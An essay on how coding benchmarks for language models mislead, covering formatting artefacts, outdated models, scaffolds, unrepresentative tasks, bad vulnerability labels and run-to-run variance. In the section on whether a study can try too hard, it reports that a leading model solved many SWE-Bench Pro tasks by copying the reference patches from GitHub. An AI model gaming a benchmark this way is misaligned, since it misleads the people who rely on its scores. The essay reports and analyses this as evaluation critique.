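In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For the coding test, they took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They gave each model the problem and a Python template, told it to write only code, and sent the whole response to LeetCode's automatic judge. A response counted as "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, meaning the code ran and passed LeetCode's tests. The share of GPT-4's responses that were directly executable fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

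The June version had started putting three backticks before and after its code. Chat programs use these marks to display code in a separate box, but Python cannot run a file that contains them, so the judge rejected the response whether or not the code was correct. The October 2023 revision of the paper gives the results with and without the extra text.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
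| GPT-4, response as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, response as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

Formatting therefore explains all of GPT-4's drop. The 18-point improvement that appears once formatting is set aside is less certain, because it amounts to only nine problems. Formatting was already causing more than half of GPT-3.5's correct solutions to be counted as failures in March.

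Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, had raised the formatting problem in July, soon after the first version of the paper appeared. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from long and expensive training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. They saw a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. Their claim that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct doesn't fit the revised paper's definition, but their main point doesn't depend on that claim.

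Their other objection was to a maths test that asked whether numbers were prime. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune, under the title *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, that accuracy had fallen from 98% to 2%. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so both were mostly guessing.

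Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the measured drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. The March version recognised about 70% of these composites, far more than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and so easy to recognise.

Part of the original finding held up. In June GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction to write only code. It also did not follow an instruction to reason step by step on the prime numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Software that passed GPT-4's answers straight to Python would have broken, although the code in them was no worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes make it hard to build reliable products.

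The revised paper's separate test of instruction-following should be read with the same caution as the coding test. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 was scored as complying 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" where the March version wrote "[yes]", and the scoring counted the capital letter as a failure.

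### Old models in new papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, education, science and coding. The most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details, mostly from abstracts. They rated each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

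The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the estimated time of testing. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place six months before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, close to the 3.52 points they found for the 746 papers that gave a date and a model with a rating. Either researchers who report dates choose newer models, or the typical paper takes closer to a year than six months to appear. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, for example, went to a journal in August 2025 and were still under revision in May 2026. For someone reading a paper on the day it comes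 out, the median gap is 14.84 points. Delay and the choice of weaker models both contribute, and the audit cannot separate their effects.

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model it was and when it was tested. But only 5% of the coding papers with accessible full texts gave a test date. Across all fields, 21% of the full texts about models with an optional reasoning mode said whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) warns that such research may become a series of snapshots that later work cannot build on.

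Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, since the gap was about the same for both. This does not show whether the negative conclusions would hold for newer models.

Some limitations found in older models certainly would not hold for newer ones. By July 2026, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks was nearly twice GPT-5's score in September 2025. On the repaired tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 11 models score between 87.2% and 99.4%. The repairs may explain some of this further increase, but none of the earlier near doubling on the public tasks. A paper written in late 2025 about what agents could not do on long tasks could easily have been out of date by the time it was published.

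Results from small models can mislead in the same way, even when the models are new. Haiku 5.5, the lowest-scoring of the 11 models, solves 27 of the 51 tasks in the benchmark's Hard split, while Opus 5 solves 50. Researchers who tested only Haiku would conclude that nearly half of these tasks were beyond current models. The two models ran with different scaffolds and effort settings, which may explain part of the difference.

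### How much does the scaffold matter?

Leaderboards suggest that the scaffold matters about as much as the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined models that appear on the SWE-bench leaderboard with two or more scaffolds and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst entries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it ran in its developer's scaffold instead of the public SWE-agent scaffold. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because teams also submit entries at different times and put different amounts of work into tuning them.

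Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) removed most of those differences. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that anyone can use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

Liu and Han compared scaffolds and models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the median comparison, switching scaffolds changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. They then ran four of the models on nearly all the remaining tasks, which gave 12 comparisons between two scaffolds. In eight of these, they could rule out a difference of more than five points, using 90% intervals.

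The exceptions went in both directions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but its scores in the two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the larger set. A researcher who tests one model in one scaffold cannot tell whether they are a bad match.

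All three scaffolds are mature products, which probably explains why the differences were smaller than on leaderboards. Connecting a scaffold badly to the benchmark can lower scores by far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The first figure alone would have made the agent look weak.

Strong models can often work around a missing tool. When Liu and Han removed either the shell or the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task. But the model could still reach the repository in another way. If a study only pastes a single function into a prompt, the model can't reach the rest of the repository.

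### Prompts, effort and limits

Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that changing only the format of a prompt can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. The evidence on reasoning effort is thinner. Liu and Han found that turning off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and raised it by two to three points in the other scaffolds. But the 11-point drop amounts to only five of 45 tasks, which could be chance.

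Gringras and Salahshoor combine published figures into a more dramatic example. They start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, apply nine restrictions in turn, such as less reasoning, fewer tools and a simpler scaffold, and arrive at 9.9%. They present this as an illustration. It can't be used to measure the effect of elicitation, because six of the nine steps are estimates and each of the three measured steps also switches to an older model.

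Limits on time and length can end an attempt that might have succeeded. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) allowed 15 minutes for each of 50 command-line tasks. With the model MiniMax M2.5, 10 to 15 of the 50 attempts in each scaffold hit either the time limit or a limit on the number of turns and failed. A 30-minute limit might have produced a higher score.

An attempt that reaches a limit might have failed even without the limit. In Liu and Han's study, nine of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode ran out of time after 96 minutes. With a much longer limit, no attempt did, and the number of solved tasks changed by one.

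They also looked for the cause of Qwen's low score in OpenCode. When a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code asks the model to continue and OpenCode does not. On the larger set of tasks, 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the maximum increased the successes on affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a gain that could still be chance. Even if the gain is real, it amounts to six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points, which leaves most of the eight-to-nine-point gap unexplained.

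### Can a study try too hard?

Companies that publish scores for their own models have an incentive to make those models look strong. A company may run its new model in the latest scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, then copy its rivals' scores from leaderboards or old announcements. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the tables that accompanied four model launches in September 2026. Opus 5 scores 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Since Meta reported the higher score for its rival, the discrepancy looks more like a difference in test conditions than an attempt to make Opus 5 look bad.

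If heavy tuning greatly inflated scores, models should do much better in their developers' own scaffolds than in others. Liu and Han found little sign of this. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and about 93% in each of the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the others. Software developers use these same products every day, so with a strong model, their choice of scaffold does not leave them far below its benchmark scores. Training a model on one scaffold may be riskier. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from a single scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

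Internet access can inflate scores much more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repairs SWE-Bench Pro, found that a leading model had copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of nearly 16 points on the 731-task benchmark. Developers normally use the web too, but a bug that no one has fixed yet has no patch to copy.

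Using the hidden tests to choose among repeated attempts also inflates scores. A high score may also be expensive to reach, which the score alone doesn't show. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Vats and Golev report a far larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. That ratio is probably too high. Their figures for Goose with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, but a scaffold normally resends the whole conversation to the model every turn, so the count for Goose probably leaves out most of that text.

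### Matching the test to the question

Weak elicitation is a mistake only when the study draws a conclusion that needs strong elicitation.

| How the study tests the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One plain prompt, no tools | What does someone get by pasting a problem into a chat window? |
| A current product, default settings, one attempt | What can a developer expect in everyday use? |
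| The best available scaffold, high effort, adapted prompts, one submitted answer | What can a skilled team get from this model now? |
| Many attempts, with the hidden tests choosing the best | Can the model produce a correct answer at all? |

A success with one plain prompt is strong evidence that the model could also succeed with more help, provided it had not memorised the answer, but a failure with that prompt is little evidence of how the model would do with more help. Researchers therefore need to try more ways of getting a model to succeed before claiming that it cannot do a task than before claiming that it can. Even after thorough testing, a failure applies only to the models and methods available at the time.

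The second row is the most useful for a company choosing a coding assistant. A score from the fourth row would lead the company to expect too much. The fourth row matters more for judging whether a model could help an attacker break into a system, because an attacker can try a hundred candidate exploits, needs only one to work, and can tell from the target system which one did.

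## Do the benchmark tasks resemble real software work?

A benchmark score is a good guide for a company choosing a coding assistant only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the company's own work. The most popular benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. The company's work may involve other programming languages, private code, vague requests and changes that no test can check.

### What SWE-bench contains

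Jimenez and colleagues took the 12 projects in SWE-bench from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. They chose popular projects because these usually have good documentation, clear rules for contributors and thorough tests.

| Kind of software | Projects (number of tasks) | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing and charts | SymPy (386), scikit-learn (229), Matplotlib (184), xarray (110), Astropy (95), seaborn (22) | 45% |
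| Websites and web requests | Django (850), Requests (44), Flask (11) | 39% |
| Tools for Python developers | Sphinx (187), pytest (119), pylint (57) | 16% |

Django supplies 37% of the tasks, and together with SymPy it supplies 54%. An agent that improved by ten percentage points on Django and nowhere else would gain 3.7 points overall, while one that went from solving none of the Flask tasks to solving all of them would gain half a point. None of the 12 projects is a phone app, a game, an operating system or a company's billing software.

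The selection rules also exclude whole kinds of work. Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, which refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), writing documentation and choosing a design normally don't produce. Jimenez and colleagues also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the human solution, because a model can't predict its name. This filter makes the benchmark fairer to models, though it missed some tasks, such as pylint-4551. It also removes many new features, which often come with new functions. Only 2.5% of the pull requests they collected became tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) call the 500-task version one of the best public tests of coding agents, but say it is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

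Later benchmarks fill some of these gaps. SWE-bench-Live has 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) lists two benchmarks that go further. DeepSWE's makers wrote 113 new tasks for 91 projects in five languages, with solutions that were never added to the projects' public code. SWE-Bench ProMax has 170 large refactoring tasks in seven languages.

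SWE-Bench Pro leaves out changes of ten lines or fewer and limits how many tasks one project can supply. It also includes new features, security changes and work on user interfaces. Deng and colleagues found that models did much worse on tasks that required changes to more files. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved over 10% of the public tasks involving ten or more files, but there were only 20 to 30 such tasks. Every task is a single change, so the benchmark doesn't measure how code holds up over months of further work.

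### Mostly Python, mostly writing code

The same preferences appear across the field. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys code benchmarks published between 2014 and 2025 to support HOW2BENCH, a checklist for benchmark makers. The survey first covered 274 benchmarks and now covers 672, of which 235 (35%) test code writing and 85 (13%) test reasoning about code. Program repair and defect detection are the next most common tasks.

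Python appears in 409 of the benchmarks, Java in 229 and C++ in 160. Cao and colleagues give Python's share as 71.5%, which is correct only if the total is 572, a number that also appears elsewhere in their paper. Out of 672 benchmarks, the share would be 61%. Python is less dominant in research papers. Of the 177 ICSE papers that Williams and colleagues reviewed, 67 studied Java and 56 studied Python.

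Nobody yet knows whether testing a model on Python makes it look stronger or weaker than testing it on another language would. Deng and colleagues found that most models did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 11% of the Go tasks and 7% of the Python tasks, but with 60 tasks in each language, that gap could easily be chance. The tasks in each language also come from different projects, so a difference in scores may reflect harder projects rather than the language.

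Benchmark makers are moving towards larger tasks. Cao and colleagues counted 35 new benchmarks in 2024 that involved whole projects, and 97 in 2025.

### Requests that are clearer than usual

Issues in SWE-bench average 195 words, and the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified removed tasks with vague descriptions. A developer using an assistant may type a single line and add details later. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) therefore rewrote formal issues as the short requests that developers send to assistants.

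SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, adds detail to its task descriptions. One task is to make Google Books a data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The description explains why the catalogue needs another source and how to tell whether the change has worked. Eight requirements then specify the files to change, the web address to call, the conditions for using Google Books, and a new function, `stage_from_google_books`. Someone would have to do much of the design before writing such a list.

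When Deng and colleagues removed these lists, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to the tests, which require particular names and behaviour and reject working solutions that differ. They did not regrade the rejected patches, so we don't know how many of them worked. A developer who sent a short request would usually accept any sensible function name, so vague wording probably lowers success rates in everyday use by less than the two thirds seen here.

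A developer can also answer a model's questions, but a benchmark normally does not let the model ask any. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests in open-source projects are part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A benchmark task made from such an exchange keeps the first message and the final code but leaves out most of the conversation in between.

### How much harder is private code?

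SWE-Bench Pro's 276 private tasks come from 18 repositories that Scale AI bought from startups. In September 2025, GPT-5 scored 15.7% on these tasks and 41.8% on the public ones, but these scores exaggerate the difference. The public score comes from runs that, according to Deng and colleagues' website, were limited to 250 turns with no cost limit. Another set of public runs was limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues use this second set to compare Claude Opus 4.1's public and private scores, and it gives a much smaller gap for GPT-5 too.

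| Model | Public tasks, with limits | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

On this basis, the models scored between a fifth and a half lower on private code than on public code. The drops for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are too large to be due to chance, but those for the other three models could be. The limits affected scores more than whether the code was private. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks with the tighter limits and 42.7% with the looser ones. OpenAI reported that public scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the 23.3% came from a run with the tighter limits, so the comparison overstates how much the models improved.

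Scores on the private tasks have since risen a great deal, though some of the rise may be because Scale ran the newer models in a different scaffold from the earlier ones. GPT-5.4's score on the private leaderboard of Deng and colleagues was 43.4% on September 14, 2026, according to a copy by the vendor Morph. That was 15.7 points, or about a quarter, below its public score. Muse Spark 1.1, which led both leaderboards, scored 10 points lower on the private one.

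A newer benchmark, Real-SWE, uses only private code, which the vendor Specific Labs licensed from companies. Specific Labs has a commercial reason to show that public benchmarks miss something. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) reports 640 runs, in which eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted ten tasks eight times.

| Model | Scaffold | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
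| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices, and the request reads like a message from a worried manager. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt however the business handles tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent has to report it and still issue the invoice. After payment, it has to file the sale with the tax service under the same invoice number. The agent must work out from the code where each of these rules belongs. Few SWE-bench tasks depend so much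 on how one business works.

Real-SWE's ten tasks can support only weak conclusions. Running each task eight times reduces the effect of luck on a model's score, but it doesn't make the tasks more typical of company work. The standard error of Fable 5.1's score would be about 5 points if it had the same chance of success on every task, and about 15 points if it always solved some tasks and always failed the others. The true figure lies between the two, and Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is 5 points, or four runs out of 80. The best score is about half the record on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but Real-SWE also has less detailed requests and more outside services, so the gap does not measure the effect of private code alone.

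Keeping tasks private also makes them harder to check. Outsiders found many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the descriptions and run the tests. Specific Labs states that its graders require only behaviour that the request mentions or that an agent could reasonably discover. Readers can't confirm this for most of the ten tasks, and a single unfair task would lower every model's score by up to ten points.

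### When the question has no answer: finding vulnerabilities

Choosing a realistic kind of task does not help much if the individual examples are wrong. Cao and colleagues found that 46% of code benchmarks were built without a quality check, 67% without removing duplicates and 80% without addressing contamination. About two thirds of the evaluations were run only once. The true figures may be lower, because Cao and colleagues counted a step as missing if the paper did not mention it. The number of benchmarks reporting checks by hand rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

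In most studies of vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, a model reads a single function and decides whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024 and found this design in 88% of them, and in 95% of those from 2024.

Researchers usually build the test data from past security fixes, labelling every function that a fix changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes harmless functions too. For example, if a programmer repairs a function by giving it an extra input for the size of a memory buffer, every function that calls it has to change. Other fixes include unrelated tidying, and some changes in the data have nothing to do with security.

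Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 functions labelled as vulnerable in Devign, a popular dataset, and judged only 24% to be vulnerable. They cite an earlier estimate of 25% for BigVul, which is also popular. Risse and colleagues checked 100 such functions from each dataset and judged 47% to be vulnerable in Devign and 39% in BigVul. The estimates may differ because deciding which function causes a flaw takes judgement, but by either count most of these labels were wrong.

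Duplicates were a separate problem, because researchers trained models on one part of a dataset and tested them on the rest. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test part were exact copies of functions in the training part. In CVEfixes, another dataset, the figure was 18.9%. Random splitting also meant that a model could be trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the faulty version.

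To avoid these problems, Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, with stricter labels and no exact copies. They also split it by date, training models on older code and testing them on newer code. The table shows F1 scores for StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags.

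| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1 |

The fall from 68.3 to 18.1 is a fairer comparison than the fall to 3.1 that Ding and colleagues emphasise, because a model that has learned from wrong labels will naturally do badly on a test with better ones. A small part of the fall to 18.1 arises because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, at 2.7% of the test set compared with 4.5% of BigVul, which lowers F1 for any detector. A detector that scored 68 on BigVul, with as many false alarms as misses, would still score about 61 if vulnerable functions were as rare as in PrimeVul. Most of the remaining fall must come from the better labels, the removal of duplicates and the split by date, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

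Accuracy, another common measure, did not reveal the problem. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 classified 97.0% of the functions correctly, but a program that called every function safe would have scored 97.3%.

Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 564 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. GPT-4 judged both correctly in 12.9% of the pairs, while random guessing got 22.7%. They conclude that it could not even outperform guessing, which is true of this score but too bleak overall. GPT-4 gave the same answer for both versions in nearly four fifths of the pairs, so one answer had to be wrong. When its answers differed, they were both right in 73 pairs and both wrong in 47. This suggests it had picked up some real differences between vulnerable and repaired code, although far too few to be useful. These results describe models from early 2024 and don't show what models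 can do in late 2026.

Judging single functions is a problem for any model. One function in Risse and colleagues' sample, from Google's TensorFlow Lite, divides a number by an input called `num_splits`. If that input is zero, the program crashes. Whether this can happen depends on whether the code that calls the function checks for zero first, and the dataset does not include that code.

Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable, but they needed information from outside the function to confirm each one. Usually they needed to know what another function does or what inputs the function can receive. They also took 90 functions labelled as safe and managed to invent surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

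The second result is less surprising than it sounds, since almost any function that uses a memory address will fail if it receives a bad one. Risse and colleagues also go too far when they treat the question as undecidable for a model. The function's code can't settle whether it is vulnerable, but it does provide evidence. A function that never checks its inputs is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does. But the models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers graded them as if the function contained enough information to decide.

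High scores on such data therefore need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how many times each word appeared in a function. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96 | 86 |
| Devign | 68 | 62 |
| DiverseVul | 48 | 11 |

The BigVul result is strong evidence that a detector can score well on that dataset without understanding the code. The Devign result shows more about F1 than about word counts, because nearly half of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable". A program that always gave this answer would have an F1 of about 65, close to the best published result. On DiverseVul, word counts did badly, so the better detectors must have used something else, which could be another accidental clue or real evidence of a flaw.

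PrimeVul has better labels and no exact copies, but it still tests models on one function at a time. Some of the low scores on it may therefore reflect missing information, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend giving models more of the surrounding code. Risse and colleagues suggest having the model produce a test case that exploits the flaw in the real program, which is closer to what security researchers do. A grader can check the answer by running the test, and a model can't pass by counting words.

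### Do benchmark makers say what they are measuring?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in language-model benchmarks of every kind. They searched the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 5.7% of these benchmarks (about 25) concern writing code, so the results describe the wider field in which software benchmarks developed.

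Of the 445 papers, 78% define the ability they aim to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are open to dispute. Only 53% offer any evidence that the benchmark measures that ability, even though the reviewers accepted a paper's own suggestion that its design captured what users want. About a third compare the models with people, and a similar share compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Just 16% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

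Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete tasks from real work. SWE-bench does better than most because it uses real issues and accepted fixes. At least 27% of the benchmarks include examples that their makers chose partly because they were easy to obtain.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Of the 445 papers, 46 had two expert reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Some of the questions, such as whether a definition is disputed, have no clear answer. Cao and colleagues closely examined 30 code benchmarks, most of them highly cited, and found similar gaps. Six had no statement of the ability being tested, and seven had no statement of the intended practical use. Without that information, readers have no stated purpose to judge the tasks against.

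## Would the study give the same result if repeated?

Most published scores come from a single run, and an agent that attempts the same tasks again rarely gets the same score.

A repeated study can give a different result for three reasons. A model's answers vary from run to run. The model or the test machine may have changed since the original study. The paper may also leave out details, so the people repeating the study unknowingly do something different. Running more attempts helps only with the variation between runs.

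### How much do scores vary between runs?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had agents attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, 60,000 attempts in all. The set-ups combined three open models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Nothing changed between runs of the same set-up, but the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. A developer could easily see a gain of two or three points just by running the same agent again.

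Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the higher settings, even though a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely next word and so should, in theory, repeat itself exactly. A server handles many requests together and splits up the arithmetic, which affects how it rounds numbers, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

In one Django task, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how the `Paginator` class steps through pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check Django's source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

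Setting the temperature to 0 to make a study repeatable may also change its result. DeepSWE-preview, a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, the setting made no detectable difference.

Results on individual tasks change more between runs than the overall score suggests. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, tested this by accident when it compared an agent working alone with one that received feedback from a simulated user. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have gone equally well. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set of first attempts and failed in the other, and with a second model 12.7% did. On one project, the score was 60% in one set and 25% in the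 other.

Most of these changes between runs cancel out across a large benchmark. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its agent with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and every score was between 17.3% and 18.7%. But the six runs together solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so the agent solved a partly different set each time. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests changes meant to improve code without altering what it does, also found fairly stable averages over five runs. Claude Code's changes left existing features working in 67% to 72% of cases, and Codex's in 63% to 69%. A single run can give a reasonable estimate of an agent's overall score, but it is weak evidence about any one task or a project with only 20 tasks.

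### How large is the margin of error?

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to include. If an agent attempts each of N tasks once and succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

If an agent solves 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 4 points, so the agent's success rate on a very large number of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 74%. On 50 tasks, the same score has a margin of about 13 points.

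Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this error into two parts: one from the choice of tasks and one from the variation between attempts at the same task. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. For example, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold, for which the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a variation between runs of 1.1 points, which leaves about 1.9 for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the total only from 2.2 points to about 1.9.

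The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but more than a third of SWE-bench's tasks come from Django, and an agent that works well with Django will tend to do well on all of them. Wang doesn't correct for this, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise answer than comparing their overall scores. Suppose model A solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and model B solves 375 (75%). If the models had attempted different sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be 5.5 points, and B's lead could be due to chance. But both attempted the same tasks, so neither had an easier set. The tasks that both solved or both failed do not help to show which is better. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not are informative. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c, the margin on the difference is

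1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

If A alone solved 40 tasks and B alone solved 65, the margin of error is 4.0 points, and B's five-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader can do this calculation only if the researchers publish the result for each task.

A reader who has only two models' scores can use the margin of error on one score as a rough margin for the difference between them. The two margins were about the same on most of the benchmarks that Wang examined, including SWE-bench Verified. At around 70% on 500 tasks, a lead of less than four points could therefore be chance. Many gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries are smaller than that.

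Repeated runs are much more useful in a task-by-task comparison, because comparing this way removes most of the error due to the choice of tasks, and the remaining error is usually variation between runs. Wang compared two ways of training the same model on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged the results from five successive points in training, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

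Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, researchers would have to run each agent about nine times to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of two points, and 36 times for one point. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, and an agent that is reliably better on those could be no better on 500 others.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

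Developers who review every patch can reject a bad one, but a company that lets an agent update its software every night without review needs the agent to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If c of n attempts were correct, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks. The model in the earlier example, which was right in three of ten attempts, has a pass@5 of 0.92 and a pass^5 of zero.

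If an agent had an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed five times in a row on about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵). But tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solved 90 tasks out of 100 and never solved the other 10 would also average 90%, but it would succeed five times in a row on 90% of tasks. Real agents fall between these two extremes.

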